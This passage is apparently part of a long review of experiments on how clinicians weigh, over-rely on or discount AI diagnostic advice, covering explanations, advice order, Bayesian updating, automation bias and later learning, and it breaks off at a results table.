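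This weakens two of the study's conclusions. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice, and inferred that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate people were more likely to be labelled deferential whether or not they were easier to mislead. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more deferential participants among them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department (Columbia DBMI), concludes that resistance to bad advice grows with clinical experience. Some of the difference between students and physicians could be because students know less dermatology. It would be fairer to compare how often each group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, regardless of what they had thought before.

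Physicians who would be more accurate on their own seem less resistant to wrong AI advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six and wrong on two. One X-ray showed a collapsed lung, which can be an emergency. Of the 158 physicians who got the right advice, 153 diagnosed it, compared with only 15 of the 57 whose advice suggested pneumonia. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of this gap reflects how much the right advice helped.

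### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. In half the design, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then were asked to reconsider once it was hidden. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the proportion labelled deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The researchers call the results on order "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

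The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 153 physicians were spread over four formats and two orders, leaving about 19 people in each combination, so the 19-point increase amounts to three or four physicians. Random assignment should have balanced skill between the two orders on average, but groups this small can easily differ. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant. Order did not significantly affect final accuracy among either physicians or lay people.

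Some research favours showing the AI's advice first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. Whether to ask clinicians for their own opinion first therefore depends on how good the AI is and whether their own view is worth protecting.

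### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2025 with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz series, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and 77 to see advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Of those 77, 24 saw a single diagnosis in about 60 words, sometimes with brief reasons. Another 30 saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a comment on each. The remaining 23 saw one diagnosis explained step by step in about 190 words.

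| Advice | Model's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (95% CI −1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points, which was only just significant (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

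Their own figures suggest another explanation. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the short answer adopted it 25.0% of the time when its brief explanation was sound and 30.6% when it wasn't. So seeing the reasoning didn't visibly protect radiologists from the model's errors. They also didn't seem to judge the advice by the quality of its reasoning, since they followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was faulty.

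The published percentages fit only one set of counts, which makes it possible to work out where the 7.2 points came from. Radiologists followed correct advice in 340 of 368 assessments (92%) with step-by-step reasoning and in 320 of 360 (89%) with the short answer. These cases made up 73.9% of all assessments with step-by-step reasoning and 66.7% with the short answer, so they account for the whole 7.2-point advantage. Roughly 4.5 points arose because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and the other 2.7 because radiologists accepted correct advice slightly more often.

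Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list of five. The list had looked like the least useful format, but on these cases it did at least as well as the others. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction removes the cases where AI support mattered most. Their objection is fair, but the experiment still cannot separate the effect of better explanations from that of better answers.

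However, when the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. In three of the seven such cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. In another case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful blind eye, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step answer gave the right diagnosis, a melanoma that had started in the eye. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. Someone who accepted its first entry would have correctly recognised a spreading cancer but scored zero, so some of the apparent over-reliance consists of near misses.

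Rejecting wrong advice didn't always lead to the right diagnosis either. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected the model's wrong answers about 70% of the time. But the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group can have correctly diagnosed no more than about 30% of the cases the model got wrong. In many of the others, they rejected the model's answer but gave a different wrong diagnosis.

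### Marks and examples on images

The chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians compared two ways of explaining a suggested diagnosis, a box around the suspicious area and a textbook-like image of the diagnosis that physicians could set beside the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also spent about four seconds less on advice with boxes, and sided with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. Boxes seem to have made advice easier to accept, much as written explanations did for lay people. The experiment didn't test advice with no explanation. Radiologists also drew the boxes and chose the comparison images, so a real system's explanations might be less apt.

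An earlier X-ray experiment did include unexplained advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) summarises the results, which Gaube and colleagues published in 2023. Annotations on the X-ray improved the accuracy of 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians, but had no significant effect on that of 106 radiologists. Radiologists probably need less help finding the abnormality, whereas an emergency physician who is told "collapsed lung" may not see it without an annotation marking the edge.

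*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a study at the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports the clearest case of explanations appearing to do harm. Seventeen radiologists, five oncologists and six other clinicians involved in breast cancer care classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in sets of ten. They classified the first set without AI. For later sets, they saw the AI's classification alone, then with probabilities, then with the tumour's location marked as well, and finally with areas of high and low confidence marked around the tumour.

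Every version of the AI support improved clinicians' accuracy, but the simplest versions improved it most. Clinicians were about 74% accurate when they saw only the AI's classification. Adding probabilities made almost no difference, and marking the tumour's location lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy with the most detailed version was 6.8 percentage points lower than with the classification alone. That version also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand.

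All the clinicians saw the versions in the same order, which makes the decline hard to interpret. They may have been tired by the fourth and fifth sets, or those images may have been harder. A loss of 7 percentage points is less than one image in ten, so a single extra mistake by the AI in a later set could account for it. Half the clinicians should have seen the versions in reverse order.

A companion paper on the same 28 clinicians, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), reports that they trusted the AI's advice less and took longer over it when its stated confidence was low. The paper also attributes over-reliance and lower accuracy to high confidence scores, but it reports a 1.5-point loss of accuracy with high confidence as significant and an 8.7-point loss with low confidence as not significant. That combination is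 unlikely in results from the same small sample, and the most likely reason is a misprint.

Explanations helped more in a melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Its 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportions of melanomas and harmless moles classified correctly. The improvement was statistically significant, but accuracy rose for only 34 dermatologists. It fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

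### Why the results disagree

In their review of 51 imaging studies, Ud Din and colleagues describe another comparison, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Heat maps improved accuracy by less than a point beyond the gain from the AI's prediction alone. The table lists this result with the others, including the effect of the heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues added to standard advice about respiratory failure.

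| Experiment | What the explanation added | Change from unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Written reasons | −8.1 points (95% CI −20.7 to 4.4) |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Probabilities and tumour location | −7.3 points |
| Neurosurgeons | Heat map | +0.8 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | +1.5 points |
| Melanoma study | Reasons for the diagnosis | +2.8 points |
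| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 points (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2) |

Chance could explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The two that tested written reasons had opposite results, but a true benefit of 2 or 3 points would fit inside both confidence intervals and would be close to what the three experiments in the middle of the table found. The largest effects in either direction come from comparisons in which the estimate is very imprecise or something besides the explanation changed. For example, the model's advice was better in Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group, and clinicians in the Stevens study always saw the detailed versions last.

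An effect of 3 points is hard to detect with samples this small. Judging by the width of Spitzer and colleagues' confidence interval, individual radiologists' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 points. The researchers would have needed about 250 radiologists in each group, ten times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two groups. Researchers need fewer clinicians if each one tries both versions in random order.

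Chance probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because the experiments also differed in what clinicians could do with the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists could compare the model's account of a scan with the scan itself. Xu and colleagues' primary care physicians could rarely name the disease from a photograph, so they had much less knowledge with which to judge a paragraph about it. The explanations also came about differently, since GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis while GPT-4V justified one made by another model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound confident.

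The effect of explanations on accuracy also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In most of these experiments, when explanations changed behaviour, they led clinicians or lay people to accept more advice but gave them little help in telling correct advice from incorrect. Both experiments with written reasons used language models that are now more than two years old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so persuasive explanations should do more for average accuracy today than they did in these trials, even if clinicians are no better at catching the remaining errors.

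### Trust and accuracy

Counting positive results can overstate the benefit of explanations, because some studies compare explained advice with no AI and so include the effect of the advice itself. Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reported a positive effect, but their count includes such studies. They cite the neurosurgeons as an example of success because the neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. However, the prediction alone had already raised it to 87.7%, and the further gain from heat maps was not significant.

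The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Only 11 of the 51 used example-based explanations, which seemed to do better than heat maps. In one of those 11, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, boxes on the patient's own image worked better than a comparison image when the advice was right. Example-based explanations include similar past cases, typical images of a disease and altered versions of the patient's own scan, and there is little reason to expect them all to work equally well.

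Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found a benefit, and both used explanations designed to discourage easy agreement. Two found harm, but neither result is reliable. The Stevens study used a fixed order, and the Pavia study had no predictions without explanations for comparison. The review also misreports the Pavia study's overall acceptance rate of 86% as the rate for wrong predictions.

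Far more studies asked clinicians whether they trusted the AI, and 24 of 33 found that explanations increased trust or confidence. But in Rosenbacke's review of ten studies published up to March 2023, explanations increased trust in only five, made no difference in three, and had varying effects in two.

Clinicians' trust in AI is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy because one often changes without the other. Gaube and colleagues' annotations made non-radiologists more accurate without changing how much they trusted the AI. In the Stevens study, accuracy fell while trust stayed about the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports in its abstract that explanations increased trust and confidence compared with plain AI, but mentions no gain in accuracy there. In Naiseh and colleagues' study of 41 physicians and pharmacists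 making decisions about chemotherapy, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but, according to Rosenbacke, did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

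## How do clinicians weigh AI advice against their own judgement?

Explanations often make clinicians follow AI advice more, which is good or bad depending on how much weight the advice deserves. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a standard to compare clinicians with.

### How far advice should move a doctor

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30%, and an AI then gives a positive result. The AI gives a positive result for 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 80% of patients who don't (its specificity), so 20% of patients without pneumonia also get a positive result. A positive result is therefore 4.5 times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without. By Bayes' rule, the doctor should multiply her odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Her odds of 30 to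 70 become 135 to 70, a probability of about 66%. If the result were negative, the likelihood ratio would be 10/80, and her estimate should fall to about 5%.

The 66% is right only if the AI's evidence is separate from the doctor's. Suppose she arrived at 30% after seeing a hazy patch on the chest X-ray, and the AI read the same X-ray. The AI tends to answer yes to hazy patches whatever their cause, so among patients with a patch like this one, it might answer yes for 96% of those with pneumonia and 48% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and her estimate should rise to about 46%. Her 30% already takes the patch into account, so the AI's answer should change her estimate only to the extent that it reflects something else in the image.

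Sensitivity and specificity describe patients in general, so they don't give her the ratio for patients like this one. An explanation could help by showing which evidence she and the AI share. If the heat map covers the patch she has already seen, the AI is relying largely on evidence she already has, and she should discount its answer. If a list of factors starts with a blood result she hadn't read, she should give the answer closer to its full weight. But even a faithful explanation wouldn't show how large the discount should be, so she would still have to guess.

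A doctor who weighs advice perfectly will still follow some wrong advice. If she puts the probability of pneumonia at 66%, she would reasonably treat the patient for it, but about a third of such patients wouldn't have it. Counting the AI errors that clinicians accept therefore can't show whether they give the AI too much weight. To find that out, researchers need to know what probability clinicians would give with and without the advice.

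### Danish physicians and an equally accurate test

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (2026), Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in six invented patients with symptoms, and to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physicians did this first from a description alone, then again with a positive or negative result. For about half of them, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. For the rest, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records to predict whether a laboratory would find bacteria. The researchers gave the dipstick and the AI tool the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (60%), and told the physicians these figures.

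A dipstick result moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, while the AI's result moved them by 10.9 points, 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw its results changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. Physicians who wrote that they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it worked were more likely to ignore it. Those who ignored it didn't differ measurably from their colleagues in age or in the quality of their prescribing, but their clinics tended to use less of other kinds of technology.

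The physicians may have been partly justified in discounting the AI's prediction, because it overlapped with what they had just read. The AI drew on the patient's medical history, and the description had already given them the patient's age, other illnesses and current prescriptions. A dipstick, by contrast, adds a new measurement. Huang and colleagues' standard doesn't allow for this overlap. But the overlap is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the same physicians made no allowance for it when the researchers pointed it out later.

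The physicians also treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. But with these figures, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative result has a ratio of one-third, so a negative result should change a physician's estimate more. The table applies Huang and colleagues' estimated weights to a physician whose initial estimate is 50%.

| Source of the result | After a positive | After a negative |
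|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighing | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| AI tool | 65% | 35% |

With the dipstick, physicians came close to the ideal. They are taught a rule of thumb that a negative strip for white blood cells helps to rule out infection. They had no such rule for the AI and did not work one out from the sensitivity and specificity alone. The mistake affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI than if it came from the dipstick. Their overall rate of prescribing after a negative result was 31% higher with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

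In three further cases, the physicians saw results from both the AI and the dipstick, which always agreed. The researchers told about half the physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added no information, and told the rest that the AI hadn't. Estimates moved by about 21 points in both groups, and the data rule out a difference of much more than 3 points. When a redundant positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result, physicians also prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as they had for similar patients after the AI result alone. That earlier rate was low because these patients had weak symptoms.

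This result weakens the hope that explanations will help by showing clinicians which evidence they share with the algorithm. The researchers told the physicians, more plainly than a heat map could, that the algorithm had already used the dipstick result, and the physicians still counted it twice. More than 75% of them considered it important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the algorithm. Huang and colleagues suggest that a tool might work better if it used such results in its prediction without displaying them, but they acknowledge that this conflicts with efforts to make AI explainable. The physicians were using the tool for the first time and never learned which patients had infections, so regular users who get feedback might behave differently.

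### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found the same two mistakes, giving an AI too little weight and counting shared evidence twice, among 227 professional radiologists. They showed the radiologists chest X-rays from past cases at Stanford's hospitals, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's probability for each abnormality. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays. The radiologists first studied 50 examples of its output and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists, since no definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities.

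CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities shrank the gap between their estimates and CheXpert's by about 18% but didn't improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. Radiologists did better with CheXpert when they had been unsure, or when it gave an abnormality a very low probability. They did worse when it gave a middling probability, or when they had already been confident that there was no abnormality.

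Extra information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who gives useless information no weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails for people who overlook the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. To find out which mistakes the radiologists were making, Agarwal and colleagues fitted their estimates to a formula:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log L+d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

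Here *q* is the radiologist's probability without the AI, *p* is her probability with it, and *L* is the likelihood ratio of the AI's output. For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and *L* is the ratio for patients whose X-rays look the same to her. In the best-fitting version, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was smaller, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also used the *L* that would be right if the AI's output were unrelated to what they had seen themselves.

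These mistakes can offset each other. The doctor who starts at 30% and has seen the same X-ray as the AI should end at 46%. If she wrongly uses the ratio of 4.5 but gives it half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she ends at 48%, close to the right answer. But if the AI had relied on a blood test she hadn't seen, the right answer would have been 66%, and she would still have ended at 48%.

Giving the AI too little weight doesn't always cancel the error of treating its output as independent evidence. Suppose an AI gives a 40% probability to an abnormality that 10% of patients have, which multiplies the odds by six. The radiologist has already studied the shadow the AI reacted to, recognised it as overlapping ribs, and put the probability at 3%. If the AI reacted to nothing else, she should stay near 3%. Treating its output as independent evidence takes her to 16%, or to 7% if she gives it half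 weight. Agarwal and colleagues show that someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight never makes a worse decision by using it, so the harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own.

The radiologists had limited room to improve on the AI. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, CheXpert would assign the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's would raise this to 88%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless people can learn to combine evidence better.

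CheXpert is seven years old, and a newer model would change these percentages. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports the same tendency to give AI too little weight, in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a precise probability.

### Students who gave explained advice too much weight

In a third experiment, people made the opposite mistake, and seeing the AI's reasons made it worse. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital, though it often calls them physicians. Each student answered 15 exam-style questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for example to lower the blood lipids of a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model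 released in 2024, and then divided the points again. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions, while the students were right on 61.7% of similar questions without advice. A random half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

| Average probability given to the correct drug | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |
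| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Giving reasons with the AI's advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. On these figures, reasons improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 44% of the time, which is a low threshold. The drop was mainly among students who had known the answer. Wrong advice without reasons had already removed most of their confidence in the correct drug, and adding reasons reduced it by another 14 points.

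Khanna and colleagues used the change in each student's estimates to calculate how accurate the student must have assumed the AI to be. Averaged over right and wrong advice, the students behaved as if the AI were right about 82% of the time when it gave no explanation and 86% when it did, but it was actually right 73% of the time. Some of the extra weight they gave to explained advice may have been sensible, since a good explanation can remind a student of a fact that settles the question, but explanations for wrong answers also persuaded them.

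The Danish physicians differed from these students in several ways that could explain the opposite result. They were experienced, knew the condition well, and saw only a positive or negative result from an unfamiliar tool, while the students read fluent paragraphs about exam questions they often couldn't answer. The two experiments don't show which difference mattered most. A training programme that urged all clinicians to trust AI more, or less, would therefore help some and make others worse.

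### When experts followed planted errors

Experience alone doesn't protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

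| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so these falls include any help that correct suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of physicians using AI, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in routine screening.

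Physicians may defer to an AI no more than they defer to a colleague. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. This is compatible with the Danish result, in which the alternative to the AI was a laboratory-style test that physicians already understood. How hard the advice is to check may matter more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which automation bias increased as checking became more complex. Checking a BI-RADS category, for example, means rating the whole mammogram again.

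An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In a study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Explanations attached to alerts could not have helped with these cancers, because the AI gave no alerts for them.

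In one randomised trial, training in AI literacy evidently didn't fully protect physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course, and they worked through six cases with the option of consulting a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

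Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The Chinese experiment tested something similar by showing some students a single recommended drug and others the AI's top two with a probability for each.

| Probability given to the correct drug when the AI was wrong | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended drug | 10.4% | 7.3% |
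| Two drugs with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities backfires, because adding reasons led to a loss of 6.6 points in that format and only 3.1 in the other. However, the difference between those losses could easily be due to chance. Their table also shows that students who saw probabilities remained more confident in the correct drug, with or without reasons. This may be partly because the screen showed a second drug, which was sometimes the correct one. But these students also gained less from the AI when it was right.

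### The GPT-4 diagnosis trial

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the best-known case of physicians failing to benefit from a better adviser. Twenty-six attending (senior) physicians and 24 residents (physicians in training) had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps.

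Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8) that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to it were slightly faster, at 519 seconds per case compared with 565, but that difference could also be due to chance.

The trial didn't record why the model's advantage disappeared. Many people have concluded that physicians reject good advice, and some may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression. But the physicians had to write their own questions for GPT-4, so others may never have obtained the answer that scored 92%. Sánchez lists both possibilities and stresses that nobody tested either. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since a language model readily writes out findings for and against every diagnosis, while a busy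 physician may leave out what seems obvious.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that later studies have been more encouraging. One randomised trial found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 for decisions about patient care, and other work suggests larger benefits when physicians receive training or when the software builds their own diagnosis into the exchange. Together with the trial of planted errors, these findings suggest that training can help physicians benefit more from good advice without helping them recognise bad advice.

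### Weighing advice in everyday practice

Clinicians were accepting machine errors long before language models. Electrocardiographs have printed automatic readings for decades, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. These were real patients, so low stakes can't explain the errors. Still, the clinicians accepted errors much less often than the radiologists who were shown planted ones.

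*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a recent trial of a chatbot for patients. To check whether physicians were copying the AI, the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether they had had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt its content directly. But the notes would also have looked alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of whether they gave it the right weight.

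In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online clinic. The model used questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments an applicant needed. It showed the spread of probabilities for each treatment and the answers that counted for and against it. The psychologists thought aloud while they used the model on four invented patients.

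One of these patients had low total scores on every questionnaire, and the psychologists found him hard to assess. The explanation highlighted a single answer, in which he had reported his phobia of bridges, and some of the psychologists realised that they had overlooked it. The explanation showed them evidence they hadn't yet taken into account, as the pneumonia example suggests it could.

The psychologists also knew that the model couldn't process what applicants had written in their own words, which one psychologist described as the source of "the most information". Several would have let it send clear cases straight to an interview, but one objected to letting it turn anyone away. Letting the model advance clear cases but not reject applicants is a sensible way to allow for evidence that only the clinician has.

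The psychologists were less careful about evidence that both they and the model used. One trusted the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then wondered whether both might be wrong. The model's agreement was weak confirmation, because it used the same questionnaires as the psychologists and had learned from the treatment choices of the clinic's own staff. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether the model improved anyone's decisions, and the psychologists were already well disposed towards AI.

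Time pressure and fatigue probably make it harder for clinicians to weigh AI advice carefully. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but the main experiments on weighing advice did not recreate those conditions. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists no time limit, and the radiologists took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's probabilities. At the Danish clinic, where screening has to be quick, one psychologist expected to look only at the chart of probabilities and to click further when a case wasn't clear-cut. If other clinicians worked the same way, they would do the least checking when the model was confident but wrong.

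## Do clinicians learn from AI advice and revise their practice?

A clinician who relies too much or too little on an AI system's advice in her first week using it might do better after a few months. By then she will have seen what happened to many of her patients and, if the system explains its advice, read hundreds of explanations. She may have learned when to doubt the system, or become better at diagnosing patients without it.

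### How to tell whether someone has learned

Learning here means that clinicians make better decisions without the AI, some time later and on new cases. Scores achieved with the AI don't measure learning, because they combine the clinician's ability with the AI's. A radiologist who copies every answer from an excellent AI will score very well but may learn nothing. The delay matters because people forget, and the cases have to be new because people can remember the answers to old ones.

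Researchers also need a comparison group, since people improve with practice. Suppose two groups of trainees both start at 60% on unfamiliar cases. One group works with an AI for six months and scores 80% with its help, while the other works alone. When both groups then take a test without AI, the first scores 66% and the second 70%. The AI group has improved by six points, but it has learned less than it would have without the AI.

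In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect:

$$\lambda=\bar{Y}_{\text{AI until now, then off}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{never AI}}$$

Each *Ȳ* is one group's average result, with all groups measured at the same time, so the skilling effect in the example is −4 points. To estimate this effect, a trial has to take the AI away from some randomly chosen clinicians and never give it to others. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice.

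Assisted and unassisted scores can differ greatly. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. A chatbot designed as a tutor raised students' practice marks by 36 points out of 100. On an exam taken without it minutes later, those students did no better than students who had practised alone (a difference of −0.4 points). An unrestricted chatbot raised practice marks by 14 points and appeared to lower exam marks by 5, but the fall did not hold up when the reanalysis properly accounted for the small number of classrooms.

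In the same paper, Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology, and some of them discussed their misconception with an AI that argued against it. Immediately afterwards, their belief in it was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale than that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. Two months later, the gap was 21 points. So an AI's arguments can change beliefs for at least two months, but an immediate test alone would have overstated the lasting effect.

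### Sixty patients and a wrong label

Doctors learn partly from what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 223 physicians in all, to find out whether outcomes can correct a mistaken AI. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug of unproven effectiveness. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

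The labels made no difference to recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The table shows their average treatment decisions and ratings, with the recovery rates those decisions would produce.

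| | Drug works: "highly sensitive" | Drug works: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, out of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Untreated, out of 30 | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
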